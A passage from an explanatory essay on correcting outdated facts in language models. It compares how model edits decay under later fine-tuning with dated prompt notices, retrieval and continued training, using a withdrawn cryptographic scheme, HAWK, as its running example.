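Further training can erase a correction that passed every test when it was made. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited several models, then trained them on unrelated tasks such as commonsense questions. Across 254 combinations of model, method and training, edits generally decayed, though by very different amounts. The table shows the share of 1,000 edits that worked before and after the extra training. LoRA trains a small add-on module, while full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

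| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, edited with MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| Llama 2, edited with AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

AlphaEdit may be fragile because of how it protects other knowledge. It makes its changes along directions in the weights that barely affect the model's existing knowledge. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite those directions without hurting performance on the new task.

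Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well models retain edited facts and facts learned in pretraining. After editing, GPT-2 XL recalled about 80% of a set of pretrained facts, and still about 80% after further training of four kinds. It generally retained edited facts less well. With one editing method, MALMEN, it retained both about equally well, except when the later training consisted of other short factual statements.

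Freezing part of the model during later training may help preserve edits, but the two studies had different results. Wen and Zhang protected the edits by training only the last few layers, far from the ones they had edited. Cheng and colleagues found that training all the unedited layers removed more edits than training the whole model. Distance from the edit may explain the difference, but the studies also used different models and methods. A developer can't assume that an edit will survive just because later training doesn't change the edited layers.

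Both studies mostly used invented or arbitrary facts, such as the claim that Apple developed Windows Mobile. A true correction might last longer if later training data supports it. Neither study tested this, and most training data on other subjects won't mention HAWK.

When a correction wears off, it helps to know what the model answers instead. Wen and Zhang sort a model's answers into the new answer, the old one, a related wrong answer and unrelated words. For HAWK, the first three might be "withdrawn", "third-round candidate" and "approved as a standard". If the old answer has returned, the developer needs to make the correction again. Unrelated words suggest that the training has damaged the model more widely, and another edit could make the damage worse.

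The developer should therefore keep a list of corrections and repeat the tests after every round of training. This is harder with open-weight models. Casper and colleagues note that these often pass through several organisations, each of which modifies the model. A correction can wear off in a later version without the original developer finding out.

### Supplying the correction from outside

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and supply the current fact with each request. The developer can put a dated notice in the system prompt, such as "HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's competition on July 29, 2026," or use retrieval, in which a program searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt.

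In Cohen and colleagues' tests, adding one sentence beginning "Imagine that" to the prompt handled ripple effects better than changing the weights. The prompt method's average score was more than 10 points above ROME's on GPT-NeoX and 29 points above on LLaMA. Its failures were also less misleading. On LLaMA, 71% of them were refusals to answer and 11% gave the old answer. The comparison somewhat favours the prompt method, because the researchers always supplied exactly the right fact, whereas a retrieval system has to find it.

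HAWK shows how that can go wrong. NIST's announcement from May lists it as a candidate. Anthropic's account of the attack also describes it as a third-round candidate, even after a July 29 update that corrected an academic affiliation. The Hacker News article says near the top that HAWK remains a candidate and reports the withdrawal only in an update at the end. Many retrieval systems split long pages into passages, so the model might receive the beginning without the update.

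Each page was accurate when it was published, yet all three can give a model the outdated answer. Preferring the newest page doesn't fully solve the problem. The Hacker News article says that NIST still listed HAWK on July 29, and the update says that its designers withdrew it later that day. For a fact like this, the system should check NIST's own list of candidates and treat news articles as evidence of what was true when they appeared. It shouldn't rely on the model alone to judge sources, because Hase and colleagues cite research showing that models often use poor signals of trustworthiness when they answer from retrieved documents.

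The table compares these two approaches with the two ways of changing the weights. Continued training here means further training on documents about the change in the facts.

| Method | Cost | Reversing it | Conflict with stored knowledge | If the source is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated notice in the prompt | Very low for a few facts, but every request has to carry the notice | Delete a sentence | The old answer is still stored and may return in indirect tasks | The model goes back to the old answer |
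| Retrieval | A search for many requests, and upkeep of the documents | Replace or remove a document | Pages can conflict with the model and with each other | The model goes back to the old answer or guesses |
| Model editing | Little computing, often only 20–40 training steps, but a lot of testing | Restore the earlier weights | Facts that depend on the old answer often don't change | The correction still works |
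| Continued training | Preparing documents, a training run and new tests | Restore the earlier weights, which also loses everything else from that run | Dependent facts have the best chance of changing | The correction still works |

Restoring the earlier weights is a simple way to undo a single edit. After hundreds of edits, undoing an early one this way means restoring the weights from before it and redoing every later edit.

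### When the weights have to change

A notice or a search is enough for most outdated facts, especially when people name the subject in their question, the source is nearly always available, and few other facts depend on the answer. These methods also suit facts that change often, such as prices or sports results, because any correction to the weights would soon be outdated too. A public chatbot that answers questions about HAWK can look up its status.

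The code review is harder because nothing in the request suggests that the standards have changed, so the model may never search for HAWK. A standing notice would solve this for one scheme, but a developer can't put every change since the end of training into every prompt. A simple program could scan the code for the names of cryptographic schemes and look each one up before the model starts, but this only works for changes that somebody has thought to check for.

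Offline use doesn't always require new weights. A company that runs a model on a secure network can install a dated list of corrections alongside it. The correction has to be in the weights if there is no room for such a list, if nobody will keep it up to date, or if other people will run the model without it, as anyone who publishes a model's weights should expect.

The case for training is strongest when a task requires long reasoning. Suppose a ten-year security plan depends on 20 facts that have changed since the model's training data ended. If the model applies each change correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A notice listing all 20 changes would help, but the model would still have to work out their consequences each time and recognize where they matter. Training documents can spell out many of these consequences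 in advance.

Continued training is a better choice for this purpose than model editing, which did poorly at carrying new facts over to related contexts in Slocum and colleagues' tests. Their training documents described false worlds, but a developer making a correction can use real announcements and news reports, adding synthetic ones only where real examples are scarce. For HAWK, the documents should include code reviews and recommendations as well as news of the withdrawal. They should also describe HAWK's time as a candidate, with dates, so that the model doesn't learn that the new status was always true.

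A developer can make the correction before the next training run by adding a dated notice to the prompt on the day of the withdrawal. The developer can then include the documents in the next regular round of training. Before deleting the notice, the developer should remove it from a test copy and ask the four HAWK questions again.
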